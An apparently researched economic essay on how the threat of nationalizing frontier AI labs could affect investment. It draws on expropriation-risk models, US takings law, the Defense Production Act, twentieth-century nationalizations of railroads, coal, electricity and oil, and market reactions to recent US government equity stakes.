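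A 10 percent yearly chance is high by historical standards. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of at least 1,535 firms whose foreign owners were forced by developing countries to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Those firms held 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned assets in those countries, or roughly 0.25 percent per year. Another estimate put uncompensated seizures at nearly 20 percent of assets between 1956 and 1972, or a little over 1 percent per year, with Cuba accounting for most of the total. At a 1 percent yearly chance of seizure, the asset in the example would lose only about $3 of its $100 value.

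Frontier labs are more obvious takeover targets than the average foreign-owned factory was. In June 2026, President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might take stakes in, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). But a stake bought at a fair price has a *k* of 1, so under the formula it costs investors nothing.

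### Why chips are less exposed than buildings

An owner who recovers the money quickly has less to lose from a seizure. The table applies the formula to four assets, each with a required return of 10 percent and a 10 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation. The depreciation rates are round-number assumptions, and the construction times fall within Epoch AI's ranges. The last column adds the chance that the state takes the project before it earns anything.

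| Asset | Yearly depreciation | Time to build | Value lost once built | Value lost when deciding to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 30% | 6 months | 20% | 24% |
| Data-center building | 5% | 18 months | 40% | 48% |
| Power plant | 3% | 2.5 years | 43% | 56% |
| Chip factory | 10% | 4.5 years | 33% | 57% |

The last column somewhat overstates the loss, because an owner whose site is half built hasn't yet spent the full amount. The table also unrealistically gives every asset the same chance of seizure. A state that wants a lab's models has little reason to take a power plant, and it could hardly take a chip factory in Taiwan.

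Spending on chips may still fall first, because their owner decides every few years whether to replace them, while the owner of a building made one decision years ago and cannot undo it.

### When the state takes only the winners

The formula assumes that a takeover is equally likely whether a lab is doing well or badly. But Aschenbrenner forecasts that the government will step in when AI is about to become powerful enough to decide a war, and by then the successful labs would also be extremely valuable.

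An investment that pays ten times the stake with a 10 percent chance, and half the stake otherwise, returns $1.45 per dollar on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5). If the state takes over the winners and pays investors only what they put in, the average falls to $0.55 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Investors would then expect to lose money, so they would not invest, even though the chance of a takeover is only 10 percent and the state would refund their full stake.

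If the state instead took labs at random, with the same 10 percent chance and the same refund, the dollar would be worth about $1.41. The timing of the takeover therefore causes nearly all of the damage. For investors to break even, the state would have to pay winners at least 5.5 times their stake, or 55 percent of what the lab was worth. Investors would also break even if they thought the state had only a 50 percent chance of taking a winner at cost.

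A takeover of failing labs, as Schneier and Sanders propose, encourages investment instead. If the state refunded investors whenever the bet failed, each dollar invested would be worth $1.90. People would then invest too much, as they do on the flood plain. A bankrupt lab would probably sell for much less than its investors had put in, but any payment above its market value would still encourage investment.

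Lab shareholders, including the cloud companies, bear most of the risk that the state will take over only the labs that succeed. They stand to lose the gains from that success, while a landlord who collects a fixed rent has no share in them.

### What has happened to investment in riskier countries?

The best-known statistical work on ownership risk supports the theory, though it is hard to apply to the United States. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon 1997; final version 2000) treats the chance of losing an asset like a higher discount rate, as the formula above does. It defines the risk broadly, to include unexpected taxes, theft and unreliable courts.

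Nobody can observe the risk of a takeover directly, so researchers inferred it from politics. They used 3,225 yearly observations of individual countries from 1950 to 1988 to estimate how investment varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions, after allowing for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of national output than monarchies did, a large difference given that the average country invested only 16 percent. Each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution was associated with 0.14 percentage points less investment.

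Bohn and Deacon combined the political factors into an index of ownership security and tested it on oil. Oil is a useful comparison for AI because investors in both must spend heavily before earning anything. A country one standard deviation safer on the index drilled 46 percent more wells and produced 25 percent more oil from reserves of a given size. Over the whole sample, owners with less secure claims pumped more slowly, apparently because they had bought less equipment, even though the risk of losing their oil gave them a reason to pump faster.

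But the index mostly measures differences between countries, and safe countries differ from risky ones in many other ways that affect investment. When Bohn and Deacon allowed each country its own baseline level of drilling or production, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect. The study is therefore good evidence that secure ownership and investment go together, but weak evidence that investment in a particular country would fall by a particular amount if ownership there became less secure. It is even weaker evidence of what would happen in a rich democracy that takes over two companies and leaves the rest alone.

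### What US law promises

American investors have stronger legal protection than the companies in Vernon's theory. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts normally measure by market value, and a federal fund pays court awards without a new vote in Congress. So *k* should be fairly close to 1 for outright seizure.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that shares are private property and that seizing half of them is still a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Sanders calls his plan a one-time 50 percent tax, but Somin thinks it would still be a taking because a major purpose is to give the government control.

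Even full compensation can leave owners with a loss if it arrives late. If they win in court after five years and receive 4 percent annual interest, but needed a 10 percent annual return, the award is worth about 76 percent of what they lost. They would also have to persuade the court that their valuation was right.

A nationalized lab's suppliers may get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court denied the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A cloud company whose contract became worthless after a takeover could face the same argument, though it would have a better claim if the government took over the contract and then broke it.

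The Constitution also limits who can order a takeover. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The decision protects the labs from a president acting alone, but Congress could still nationalize them by law.

Ackerman's plan relies on the Defense Production Act for this, but the Act no longer lets the president requisition property. Congress let that power lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Act still lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.

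Use of the Defense Production Act could still cost a lab a great deal. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers it well established that the government can make a company fill government orders for an existing product before other customers' orders. It's much more doubtful that the government could force a lab to retrain a model, because the Act doesn't clearly let it demand a product that a company doesn't make. The government has barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows whether it could claim most of a lab's computing capacity. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's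 behavior.

Investors are least protected against government pressure that stops short of confiscation. Somin notes that a government could obtain shares through regulatory threats or subsidies, which are open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. A regulation that lowers a company's value usually doesn't entitle its owners to compensation unless the effect is extreme. If export controls halved the value of a $1 trillion lab and the state then bought it at the market price, the owners would get $500 billion. Courts often ignore a fall in price caused by a planned taking, but the owners would have to prove the connection.

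Labs have also invoked the Fifth Amendment against milder rules. xAI argued that a California law requiring disclosures about training data would take its trade secrets without payment. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed.

The statutes can change before a data center pays for itself. Congress has reauthorized the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and let it lapse for part of autumn 2025. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the history. The Act was next due to expire on September 30, 2026, but in October the administration announced that it would use the Act to increase fuel production. A House committee had voted 41–0 in April for a bill to modernize it.

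### Pricing a lab that loses money

OpenAI still loses money, so most of its value comes from profits it may earn years from now. Takeover risk reduces that value more than it reduces the value of a chip already earning rent. Suppose profits start in five years and then stay level, and investors want a 10 percent return. A 2 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation would lower the lab's value by 25 percent, and a 10 percent chance would lower it by 70 percent.

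If OpenAI's new valuation of $1.25 trillion reflects no risk of a takeover, a 2 percent chance of one would reduce it to about $940 billion. OpenAI would then have to sell 11 percent of itself to raise $100 billion, instead of 8 percent. Its shareholders would dislike that, but it could still buy as many chips. At a 10 percent chance, it would have to sell about 26 percent, and some investors might doubt that it could raise money again the next year.

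The owners and the state would also have to agree on what such a company was worth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes frontier labs as commercially fragile because borrowing far exceeds earnings and they depend on the market's continued confidence. A government could use that argument to justify offering less than the latest share price. The owners would reply that buyers had recently paid that price. Anthropic's owners have a stronger case than OpenAI's, since Anthropic's shares now trade every day, while OpenAI's valuation comes from occasional private deals.

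How much investors would receive depends heavily on how the government calculates compensation. Refunding the roughly $248 billion that Anthropic has raised would give its investors about a sixth of what the company was worth at its listing. Investors would treat that as confiscation, even though a politician could call it full repayment.

### What could make a promise credible

A speech promising not to seize the labs wouldn't reassure investors much, and a law would reassure them only somewhat more, because a later Congress could repeal it. A contract is harder to escape. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. A contract with a lab could fix how to value its shares, for instance at their average price over the year before any talk of a takeover. That would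 prevent the state from lowering the price before it buys. A formula based on market value would also protect investors in the labs that succeed, which a refund of their original stake would not.

The government could instead promise a period of undisturbed sales, much as a patent protects an inventor for a fixed number of years. Five or six years would be long enough for investors to recover most of what they spent on chips, but data-center buildings would need a longer guarantee.

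Some foreign investors also have protection from international investment agreements, which now make it harder for governments to force new terms on them, according to *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*. But an American pension fund with shares in an American lab generally can't use these agreements against its own government.

The US government's need for future investment also gives it a reason to treat investors well, as in Thomas and Worrall's model. It depends on private money for far more than AI, so a seizure could raise the cost of capital in other industries too. But its recent conduct makes its intentions harder to judge. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and had no exit strategy. Press (2026) adds in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s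 Equity Stakes* that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its own stakes. Investors can estimate the cost of a known rule, even an expensive one, more easily than the cost of a power whose limits nobody has explained.

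## What happened after earlier nationalizations?

When governments took over railroads, mines, power companies and oil fields in the twentieth century, they often invested more than the private owners had, but the extra investment didn't guarantee higher output. In Venezuela, investment rose tenfold within seven years of the takeover while oil output kept falling.

### American railroads, 1918–1920

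The US government ran most of the country's railroads for 26 months from January 1918. Shareholders kept their shares, but the government decided what the railroads carried and built.

U.S. railroads had been short of capital for years before the government took them over. Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, blames the shortage on rising costs, which regulators wouldn't let the companies pass on to customers. Net operating income fell from $805 million in 1910 to $679 million in 1915. It recovered to $1,058 million in 1916, but by then investors preferred munitions plants and other industries with better prospects. When the country entered the First World War, traffic jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports, and President Woodrow Wilson took control.

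In the Federal Control Act, the U.S. Congress (1918) promised each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Congress set aside $500 million, partly for new equipment, and let the president order improvements and lend the companies the money for them. A railroad that paid for an approved improvement itself would earn a return on the cost, so its owners had less reason to fear that the state would take the benefit of new investment.

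Financial History (2024) reports that the government put experienced railroad managers in charge of whole regions and told them to set aside their loyalty to their old companies. Customers still paid for freight, at higher rates, and the railroads carried more in 1918 than in any previous year.

The railroads' capital spending was $592 million in 1918 and $571 million in 1919, mostly funded by government advances that the companies later repaid. The railroads' own purchases of new equipment fell by 60 percent between those years, from $161 million to $64 million, while the government's doubled to $239 million. Public money was replacing private money, at least for locomotives and cars. Private owners quickly resumed investing after government control ended, spending $653 million in 1920 and, after a dip, $1,059 million in 1923.

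The government had trouble planning beyond the emergency. The law let it keep the railroads for only 21 months after the peace. William McAdoo, who ran them, said in Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* that this was too little time to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system.

The same compensation formula would work badly for an AI lab. Anthropic still had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a payment based on its average past operating income could be zero. Congress foresaw a similar problem and allowed a different payment where a railroad's recent investment hadn't yet shown up in its income. It also required the government to return each railroad in about as good repair as it had found it. That requirement would do little to protect an owner of AI chips, because a chip in perfect repair can still be obsolete after 26 months.

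### Coal and electricity in Britain and France

Britain nationalized its coal mines in January 1947 and its electricity industry in April 1948. Coal owners received about £165 million in government stock for the collieries' main assets. Shareholders in electricity companies received Treasury-guaranteed bonds, in amounts based on the stock market value of their shares. Town councils, which owned many of the electricity suppliers, got little more than relief from their debts.

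Private owners had let many British pits fall behind their European rivals. In 1950 the new National Coal Board planned to invest £635 million over 15 years, nearly four times the purchase price of the collieries. Most colliery managers kept their jobs, although Charles Reid, a leading mining engineer on the board, resigned in 1948 because he thought the organization too centralized. Output rose from about 190 million tonnes in 1946 to about 230 million in 1952, but Britain had produced roughly as much in 1938, so the increase was largely a recovery from the war. The government also pressed the board to sell coal for less than foreign buyers would have paid, which left the board less of its own money to invest.

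British electricity output roughly doubled in the ten years before nationalization and doubled again in the ten years after. Most of the engineers stayed. The industry borrowed with a Treasury guarantee and, from 1956, mainly from the Treasury itself. This kept borrowing costs low, but power stations had to compete with everything else the government wanted to build. In the late 1940s ministers restricted power-station construction to save steel and money, despite frequent power cuts.

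France merged more than a thousand electricity and gas companies into two state firms in 1946. The electricity firm, Électricité de France (EDF), kept most of the industry's engineers. The former owners received bonds that the state could take up to 50 years to repay. State loans and American Marshall Plan aid helped pay for new dams and power stations, and French electricity output tripled from about 23 terawatt-hours in 1946 to about 72 in 1960.

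After the oil shock of 1973, the French government ordered a rapid switch to nuclear power. By 1990 EDF had started up about 50 new reactors, and nuclear power's share of French electricity had grown from less than a tenth to about three quarters. EDF borrowed much of the money, some of it abroad, and repaid it from customers' bills. It ordered reactors in batches of nearly identical design, so its main supplier, Framatome, could invest in factories with some confidence that more orders would follow. But demand grew more slowly than EDF had expected, and by the late 1980s EDF had more capacity than France needed.

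The French nuclear program is the best evidence that a nationalized company can build expensive, complicated equipment quickly. But EDF had advantages that an AI lab would lack. Its customers couldn't easily switch to another supplier, and a reactor could repay its cost over several decades.

### Mexican oil, 1938

In March 1938, after a labor dispute, President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized the foreign oil companies in Mexico. *The Empire Struck Back*, a history of the companies' compensation, shows that the industry was already shrinking, with the value of investment in it falling from $540 million in 1924 to $126 million in 1936. The companies stopped investing when salt water flooded their fields and new wells produced less oil. Fear of a takeover wasn't the main cause, because they had kept drilling after output peaked in 1921.

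Mexico eventually paid generously. The table gives the value in 1938 of payments that Mexico spread over many years.

| Company | Market value before the takeover | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican Petroleum (owned by Standard Oil of New Jersey) | $19.2 million | $19.4 million |
| Mexican Eagle (controlled by Royal Dutch Shell) | $12.2 million | $43.6 million |

The payments came late. The American companies waited for a settlement that Washington brokered in the early 1940s, and Mexican Eagle received its last payment in 1962.

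Mexico's new state oil company, Pemex, had trouble raising money and buying machinery. Foreign specialists left, and Mexican employees took over their work. Between 1937 and 1939, the number of employees grew by 45 percent while output fell by about 9 percent, from 47 million barrels to 42.5 million. *Petroleum Development in Mexico during 1939* (Armstrong, 1940) gives the 1939 output figure. Exports fell by half after the expropriated companies organized an embargo, according to *Milestones*, a US State Department history. Pemex turned to Mexican drivers and factories, whose demand was growing fast, but it still needed a government subsidy in 1940.

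After Mexico nationalized its oil industry, it had to settle with the old owners to get new foreign money. In 1943 the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, provided $10 million for a refinery and for Mexico's most promising oil field, Poza Rica. When Mexico sought another $150 million in 1946, Washington held back until Mexico had settled with Mexican Eagle, one of the old owners. Production and government revenue picked up only after the American loans.

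Mexico's oil production stayed far below that of Venezuela, its main Latin American rival, for decades. In 1955, when private companies still ran Venezuela's fields, Mexico produced only 11 percent as much oil, according to *Mexico's Nationalized Oil Industry*. But Mexico's refineries had expanded, and the country was using much more of its own oil. A government that wants fuel for the home economy may count that as a success even if output and exports disappoint.

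### Oil in Venezuela and Saudi Arabia

Venezuela took 17 years to nationalize its oil, according to *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*. In 1958 the government raised its share of oil profits from 50 to 65 percent and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Çakır Melek (2014) reports in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* that capital expenditure in the industry fell by more than 70 percent within three years, while oil companies elsewhere kept theirs steady. The companies pumped more from existing fields and explored less for new oil. By the early 1970s the government was taking about 90 percent of profits, and under a 1971 law the companies' equipment would pass to the state when their concessions ran out.

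Venezuela's takeover of its oil industry, completed at the end of 1975, was orderly. The companies accepted about $1 billion in compensation, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Theft That Never Was* (2025). The law capped this at the net value of their property, plants and equipment, so they received nothing for the profits they might have made from oil still in the ground. The new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), kept many Venezuelan managers and the working methods of Shell and of Exxon's subsidiary Creole.

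PDVSA also had plenty of money because oil prices had soared. Investment grew more than tenfold between 1975 and 1982, compared with about threefold in the United States and Canada and more than fivefold in the Middle East. Spending on exploration grew sixteenfold. Yet in 1985 the industry produced only 45 percent as much oil as in 1970, and output per worker had fallen to 28 percent of its 1970 level.

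Çakır Melek thinks the loss of foreign experts explains much of this. Foreigners held a quarter of the industry's white-collar jobs in 1957, including the most important technical and managerial ones, but only 4 percent by the time of the takeover. Venezuela hired many more workers without fully replacing the expertise. In a model of the industry that treats foreign skills as hard to replace, the expected takeover accounts for 80 percent of the path of productivity between 1961 and 1980 and lowers profits by 65 percent. In the same model, a sudden takeover would have done more harm at first but less in the long run. These results depend on how hard foreign skills were to replace, and the companies may also have used up the easiest oil before they left.

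Saudi Arabia kept its foreign experts when it nationalized its oil company, Aramco. It bought the company from four American owners in stages, from a quarter share in 1973 to full ownership by 1980. It negotiated payment for the shares and kept the former owners on to run the fields. Foreigners still made up almost half of the staff. Saudi output rose by 167 percent between 1970 and 1980, while Venezuela's fell by more than 40 percent.

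Geology accounts for some of that difference, since Saudi oil was abundant and cheap to extract. The Saudi government also cut production sharply in the early 1980s to support prices. The comparison is still useful because both governments took over in the same decade, with oil revenue to spend. Saudi Arabia bought the company without replacing the people who ran it at the same time.

Venezuela lost far more expertise in 2003, when President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of PDVSA, the state oil company, after a strike aimed at forcing him out. That was roughly two in five of its workers. The government also spent much of the company's income on social programs. In 2007 it took majority control of several large foreign projects. BP, Chevron, Total and Statoil accepted minority stakes, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, as a VoxEU article describes. An arbitration panel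 awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in 2019, and the company had to pursue Venezuelan assets abroad to collect it.

Venezuela's oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day before the strike to about 1.5 million in 2018. The United States had not yet banned imports of Venezuelan oil. Oil prices more than tripled in the first five years of that period, which should have made investment easier.

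Foreign companies returned to Venezuela in the 1990s, when the country reopened its oil industry. Manzano and Monaldi, in *The Political Economy of Oil Production in Latin America*, describe a large rise in investment across the region then, led by private companies in most countries. Nationalization therefore didn't keep private money away permanently, but it took about 15 years and a change of policy to bring it back, and the companies that returned to Venezuela later faced a second takeover.

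### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments don't choose which industries to nationalize, or when, at random. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to take over foreign-owned oil companies when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. An earlier version, which covered 73 takeovers up to 2002, also found that the same country was more likely to seize oil companies at times when it had fewer checks on its leaders.

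Governments sometimes seize oil companies when prices rise, even though a tax that rose with the oil price would bring in revenue and leave the companies a reason to invest. High prices also make governments more tempted to break a promise to stop at taxes. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which uses data on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, adds that companies don't know how much a government would lose by seizing them, so even the best contract they could sign would sometimes end in seizure.

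The timing of a nationalization distorts simple comparisons of investment before and after it. Suppose an industry normally invests $100 billion a year, but invests $150 billion when prices are high. If the state takes it over at the peak and prices then return to normal, investment falls by a third even if the takeover had no effect. If the state instead takes over when the industry is failing and has cut investment to $50 billion, investment doubles once conditions return to normal, again even if the takeover had no effect.

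British coal and the American railroads were both short of investment before the state took them over, so any later recovery would make nationalization look more effective than it was. A takeover of the leading AI labs in 2026 would carry the opposite risk. Capital spending has been growing at a record pace, so a slowdown that would have happened anyway could look like the result of nationalization. If the state stepped in only after investors had abandoned the labs, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the bias would again favor nationalization.

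Fear of a takeover can also distort the baseline. Venezuelan investment in 1975 was a poor starting point because companies had for years expected to lose their property. By then, investment had fallen 70 percent from its 1958 level. It then rose tenfold by 1982, to about three times what it had been in 1958. But US consumer prices also more than tripled between 1958 and 1982, so after inflation, PDVSA's investment boom did little more than restore the 1958 level.

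Comparing a nationalized industry with the same industry in other countries helps show what nationalization did, but it isn't an independent test if those countries are nationalizing too. Mahdavi (2014) argues that a takeover does a government less harm when many others have already carried one out, so takeovers come in waves. Mexico is a useful comparison for Venezuela. Its oil industry had been state-owned since 1938, and it more than quadrupled production in the 1970s, so state ownership alone can't explain Venezuela's decline.

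Çakır Melek also compared output per oil worker in four countries with that in the United States, over the five years before and after each takeover. Relative to the American level, it fell by 30 percent in Algeria, 34 percent in Venezuela, 53 percent in Peru and 60 percent in Colombia. But American productivity rose by about 30 percent between 1976 and 1985, so a country whose own productivity stayed flat over those years would have appeared to lose almost a quarter.

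### State and private companies compared

In *Does ownership matter?* (2009), Wolf compared state and private oil and gas companies rather than following one takeover. The data cover the world's 50 largest in each year from 1987 to 2006, 87 companies in all. Wolf's 2008 working paper gives detailed results from the same data, adjusted for factors such as the oil price and each company's mix of drilling and refining.

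| Measure | Fully state-owned company outside OPEC, compared with a similar private one |
|---|---|
| Output for each dollar of assets | 7–18% lower |
| Output per employee | 17–32% lower |
| Employees for each dollar of assets | 23–71% higher |
| Revenue for each unit of output | 8–22% lower |

State companies in OPEC, the group of major oil exporters, did better than private ones on several measures. They produced about 70 percent more for each dollar of assets, perhaps because their oil was easier to reach. Some of the weakness of state companies outside OPEC reflects what governments asked for, such as extra jobs or cheap fuel. An AI lab would look inefficient in the same way if the state wanted it to serve public agencies at a loss.

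The state companies pumped their oil more slowly. Wolf estimates that with 4.4 billion barrels of reserves, a typical private company would produce 297 million barrels a year and a state company outside OPEC 218 million. Slower production isn't necessarily a failure, because a government may want to leave oil in the ground for later. But delaying the use of AI chips would be a mistake, because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them.

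The study offers little evidence about the moment of nationalization because its data begin after the wave of takeovers in the 1970s. The 28 companies that changed ownership did so because governments sold shares to private investors. Wolf and Michael Pollitt examined such sales separately and found that capital expenditure rose by 47 percent and output by 40 percent over the seven years around a state oil company's first share offering.

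If nationalization simply reversed that change, capital expenditure would fall by about a third. But governments choose when to sell, and may prefer to sell when a company has good prospects. Many of the improvements came before the sale, as managers prepared for it. Most were possible even when the government sold only part of the company, which gives some support to the idea that a lab with outside shareholders and a large state stake could invest much as a private one does.

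Private owners have their own reasons to cut investment. After the oil price crashed in 1998, most private oil companies reduced their budgets and approved only projects that would be profitable at very low prices. Publicly traded companies seem to have done the same even when the state held a majority, while fully state-owned companies did not. When investors are nervous, as in autumn 2026, a state owner might keep investing when shareholders would stop.

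Competition may affect a firm's efficiency more than ownership does. Wolf cites two studies, by Caves and Christensen in 1980 and by Martin and Parker in 1995, that found public and private firms about equally efficient when they faced competition. *State ownership reinvented?* likewise argues that state firms competing with private ones may have advantages of their own. On this evidence, a nationalized OpenAI that still had to compete with Google would have a better chance of staying efficient than a national lab with no rivals.

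### What carries over to AI labs

The table compares the takeovers by features that might explain their results.

| Takeover | Who paid for new equipment | Skilled staff | Sales | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1918–20 | Mostly federal loans | Stayed | Continued, at higher rates | Spending of nearly $600 million a year |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Pemex, with US loans from 1943 | Foreign experts left | Exports halved; home sales grew | Output 9% lower in 1939 than in 1937 |
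| French electricity, 1946 | State loans, US aid, later bonds | Stayed | Continued | Output tripled by 1960 |
| British coal, 1947 | Mostly state loans | Mostly stayed | Continued, at low prices | Output up by a fifth by 1952 |
| British electricity, 1948 | Guaranteed bonds, later state loans | Stayed | Continued | Output doubled in ten years, as before |
| Saudi oil, 1973–80 | Oil revenue | Stayed, including foreigners | Continued | Output up 167% from 1970 to 1980 |
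| Venezuelan oil, 1976 | Oil revenue | Most foreign experts had left | Continued | Investment up tenfold by 1982; output still falling |
| Venezuelan oil after 2003 | A smaller share of oil revenue | About 18,000 dismissed | Continued | Output down by half by 2018 |

The amount of compensation doesn't explain which industries did well. Mexico paid Mexican Eagle more than three times its market value, yet Pemex struggled for years. Venezuela paid nothing for future profits, and investment rose sharply. Compensation mattered more to outside lenders, as Mexico found when it needed American credit. A nationalized AI lab would also depend heavily on outsiders, because cloud companies own most of the chips it uses.

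Where investment rose, the state had steady access to money, whether from customers, the Treasury or high oil prices. The state also needed skilled people to turn that money into output, and it kept most of them except in Mexico and Venezuela. Eight cases are too few to separate these influences properly. The British, French and American takeovers also happened in rich countries with strong courts and plenty of trained engineers.

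An AI lab would probably lose staff more easily than those industries did. A British mining engineer who disliked the National Coal Board had few other employers at home, because the state had taken over almost the whole industry. A researcher at a nationalized Anthropic could move to Google DeepMind. Nationalizing every American lab would prevent such moves, but some researchers could still go abroad, and it would remove the competition that may keep a state firm efficient. Saudi Arabia's approach would be more promising. The state could own the lab but leave its managers in charge and match private-sector pay.

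Investment mistakes would show up sooner at an AI lab than at a power company, because chips lose value faster. If a power company's equipment lost 3 percent of its value a year and the company stopped buying more, the equipment would take about 23 years to lose half its value. AI chips that lost 30 percent a year would take about two. A two-year budget dispute might hardly affect a power grid, but it would leave a lab far behind its competitors. The lab could also recover faster, since a later government could replace all its chips within a few years if it had the money and the staff.

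All eight industries kept selling to customers, so none of them shows what happens when the state withdraws a product to keep it secret. EDF could repay its lenders because households went on paying for electricity. A lab that trained models only for the government would have no such income.

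## How have investors reacted to US government stakes and controls?

Share prices mostly rose when the US government bought into companies in 2025 and 2026, and some of those companies then raised private money more cheaply. Results were best where the government also promised to buy the company's products. However, a share price can rise despite a loss, and none of these deals was a takeover.

### How an event study works

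An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of companies that newly qualified for certain restricted stock indexes, uses the standard method. It first works out how each share normally moves with the market, using about 220 trading days that end 30 days before the news:

r = α + βm + ε

Here *r* is the share's return on a given day and *m* is the market's. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, α is its average drift, and ε is whatever remains. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that the market doesn't explain:

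abnormal return = r − (α + βm)

Suppose the market rises 1 percent on the day of an announcement. A share with a β of 1.5 and no drift should rise 1.5 percent, so if it rises 6 percent, the abnormal return is 4.5 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Choosing the right days is harder. *Wartime Controls, Political Connections, and the Pricing of Zaibatsu Rents in Japan* (2026), which covers 1930 to 1943, explains that leaks can move a price before an announcement. If the news spreads slowly, the price may barely move on the day itself but move a lot over the next few days. A longer window captures these effects, but also unrelated news. Journalists and banks usually quote raw price changes over months or a year, which include the effects of everything else that happened to the company and its industry.

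### New money or a claim on old money

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and makes magnets from them. MP Materials (2025) announced that the stock would convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. The Pentagon also promised a $150 million loan, a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for the company's main product for ten years, and buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years after its construction. Argus, which tracks commodity prices, put the Chinese benchmark price at about $63 per kilogram on the day of the announcement, so the price guarantee was worth about $47 million per thousand tonnes.

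MP Materials' shares rose more than 50 percent in a day to $45.23, adding about $2.5 billion to the company's value, according to SMM's *US DoD to Become Largest Shareholder in MP Materials* (2025). The previous price must have been about $30, so the government paid roughly the market price and also received a warrant to buy more shares. The share purchase itself therefore gave the other owners little. Most of their gain must have come from the guarantees, and perhaps from hopes of further government help.

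A week later, MP sold 11.8 million new shares at $55 and raised about $650 million (Business Wire (2025)). To raise that much at the old price, it would have had to sell almost 22 million. Two banks had also committed to lend $1 billion for the new factory. Private investors and lenders were ready to supply three times as much as the Pentagon's $550 million in stock and loans. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, attribute the rise in the share price to the private deals that followed as well as the Pentagon's. Still, this is the clearest recent case in which a government stake came with more private investment.

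Intel's deal in August 2025 brought much less new money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for up to 433 million shares, about a tenth of the company. But $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had already won for building chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the government. Intel got some of the money sooner and no longer had to meet most of the obligations attached to the factory grants. In return, its shareholders gave up stock worth about $11 billion, since the government paid roughly 20 percent less than the market price, according to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025).

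The US government normally has to vote with Intel's board. It can buy another 240 million shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business, which makes selling that business more expensive. Intel warned investors that other governments might now want shares in exchange for grants, which could raise its cost of capital. It also warned that foreign countries, where it made 76 percent of its sales, might impose extra rules on a company partly owned by the US government.

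Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner* reports that Intel's shares rose more than 50 percent in about a month after the government bought its stake. Nvidia agreed during that month to invest $5 billion at $23.28 a share, 14 percent more than the government had paid, so the government's purchase can't explain the whole gain. Demand for AI chips and news of a deal with Apple later lifted the shares further. By June 2026 they had risen more than sixfold, but Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* argues that this hardly vindicates the purchase. An event study covering the whole year would at least have to subtract the rise in other chipmakers' shares.

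Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* counts 37 such deals since January 2025, worth about $27.6 billion. The investment bank found that shares usually jumped on the announcement and that later performance depended on the deal's terms. In the table, the figure for Lithium Americas comes from Jefferies, and the figures for the other companies come from Rami and Griffin (2026), *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*.

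| Company | What it gained | What its owners gave up | Share price by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | New money, a price floor and guaranteed buyers | Up to 15% of the company | Up 87%, but down 27% from its peak |
| Intel | Earlier payment of promised grants, with fewer conditions | About 10% | Up more than 300%, but down 37% from its peak |
| Trilogy Metals | Government investment and approval for a road to its mining claims | 10% | Up 73%, after a fivefold jump within days |
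| Lithium Americas | Changes to an existing federal loan | A government stake | Down by about half |

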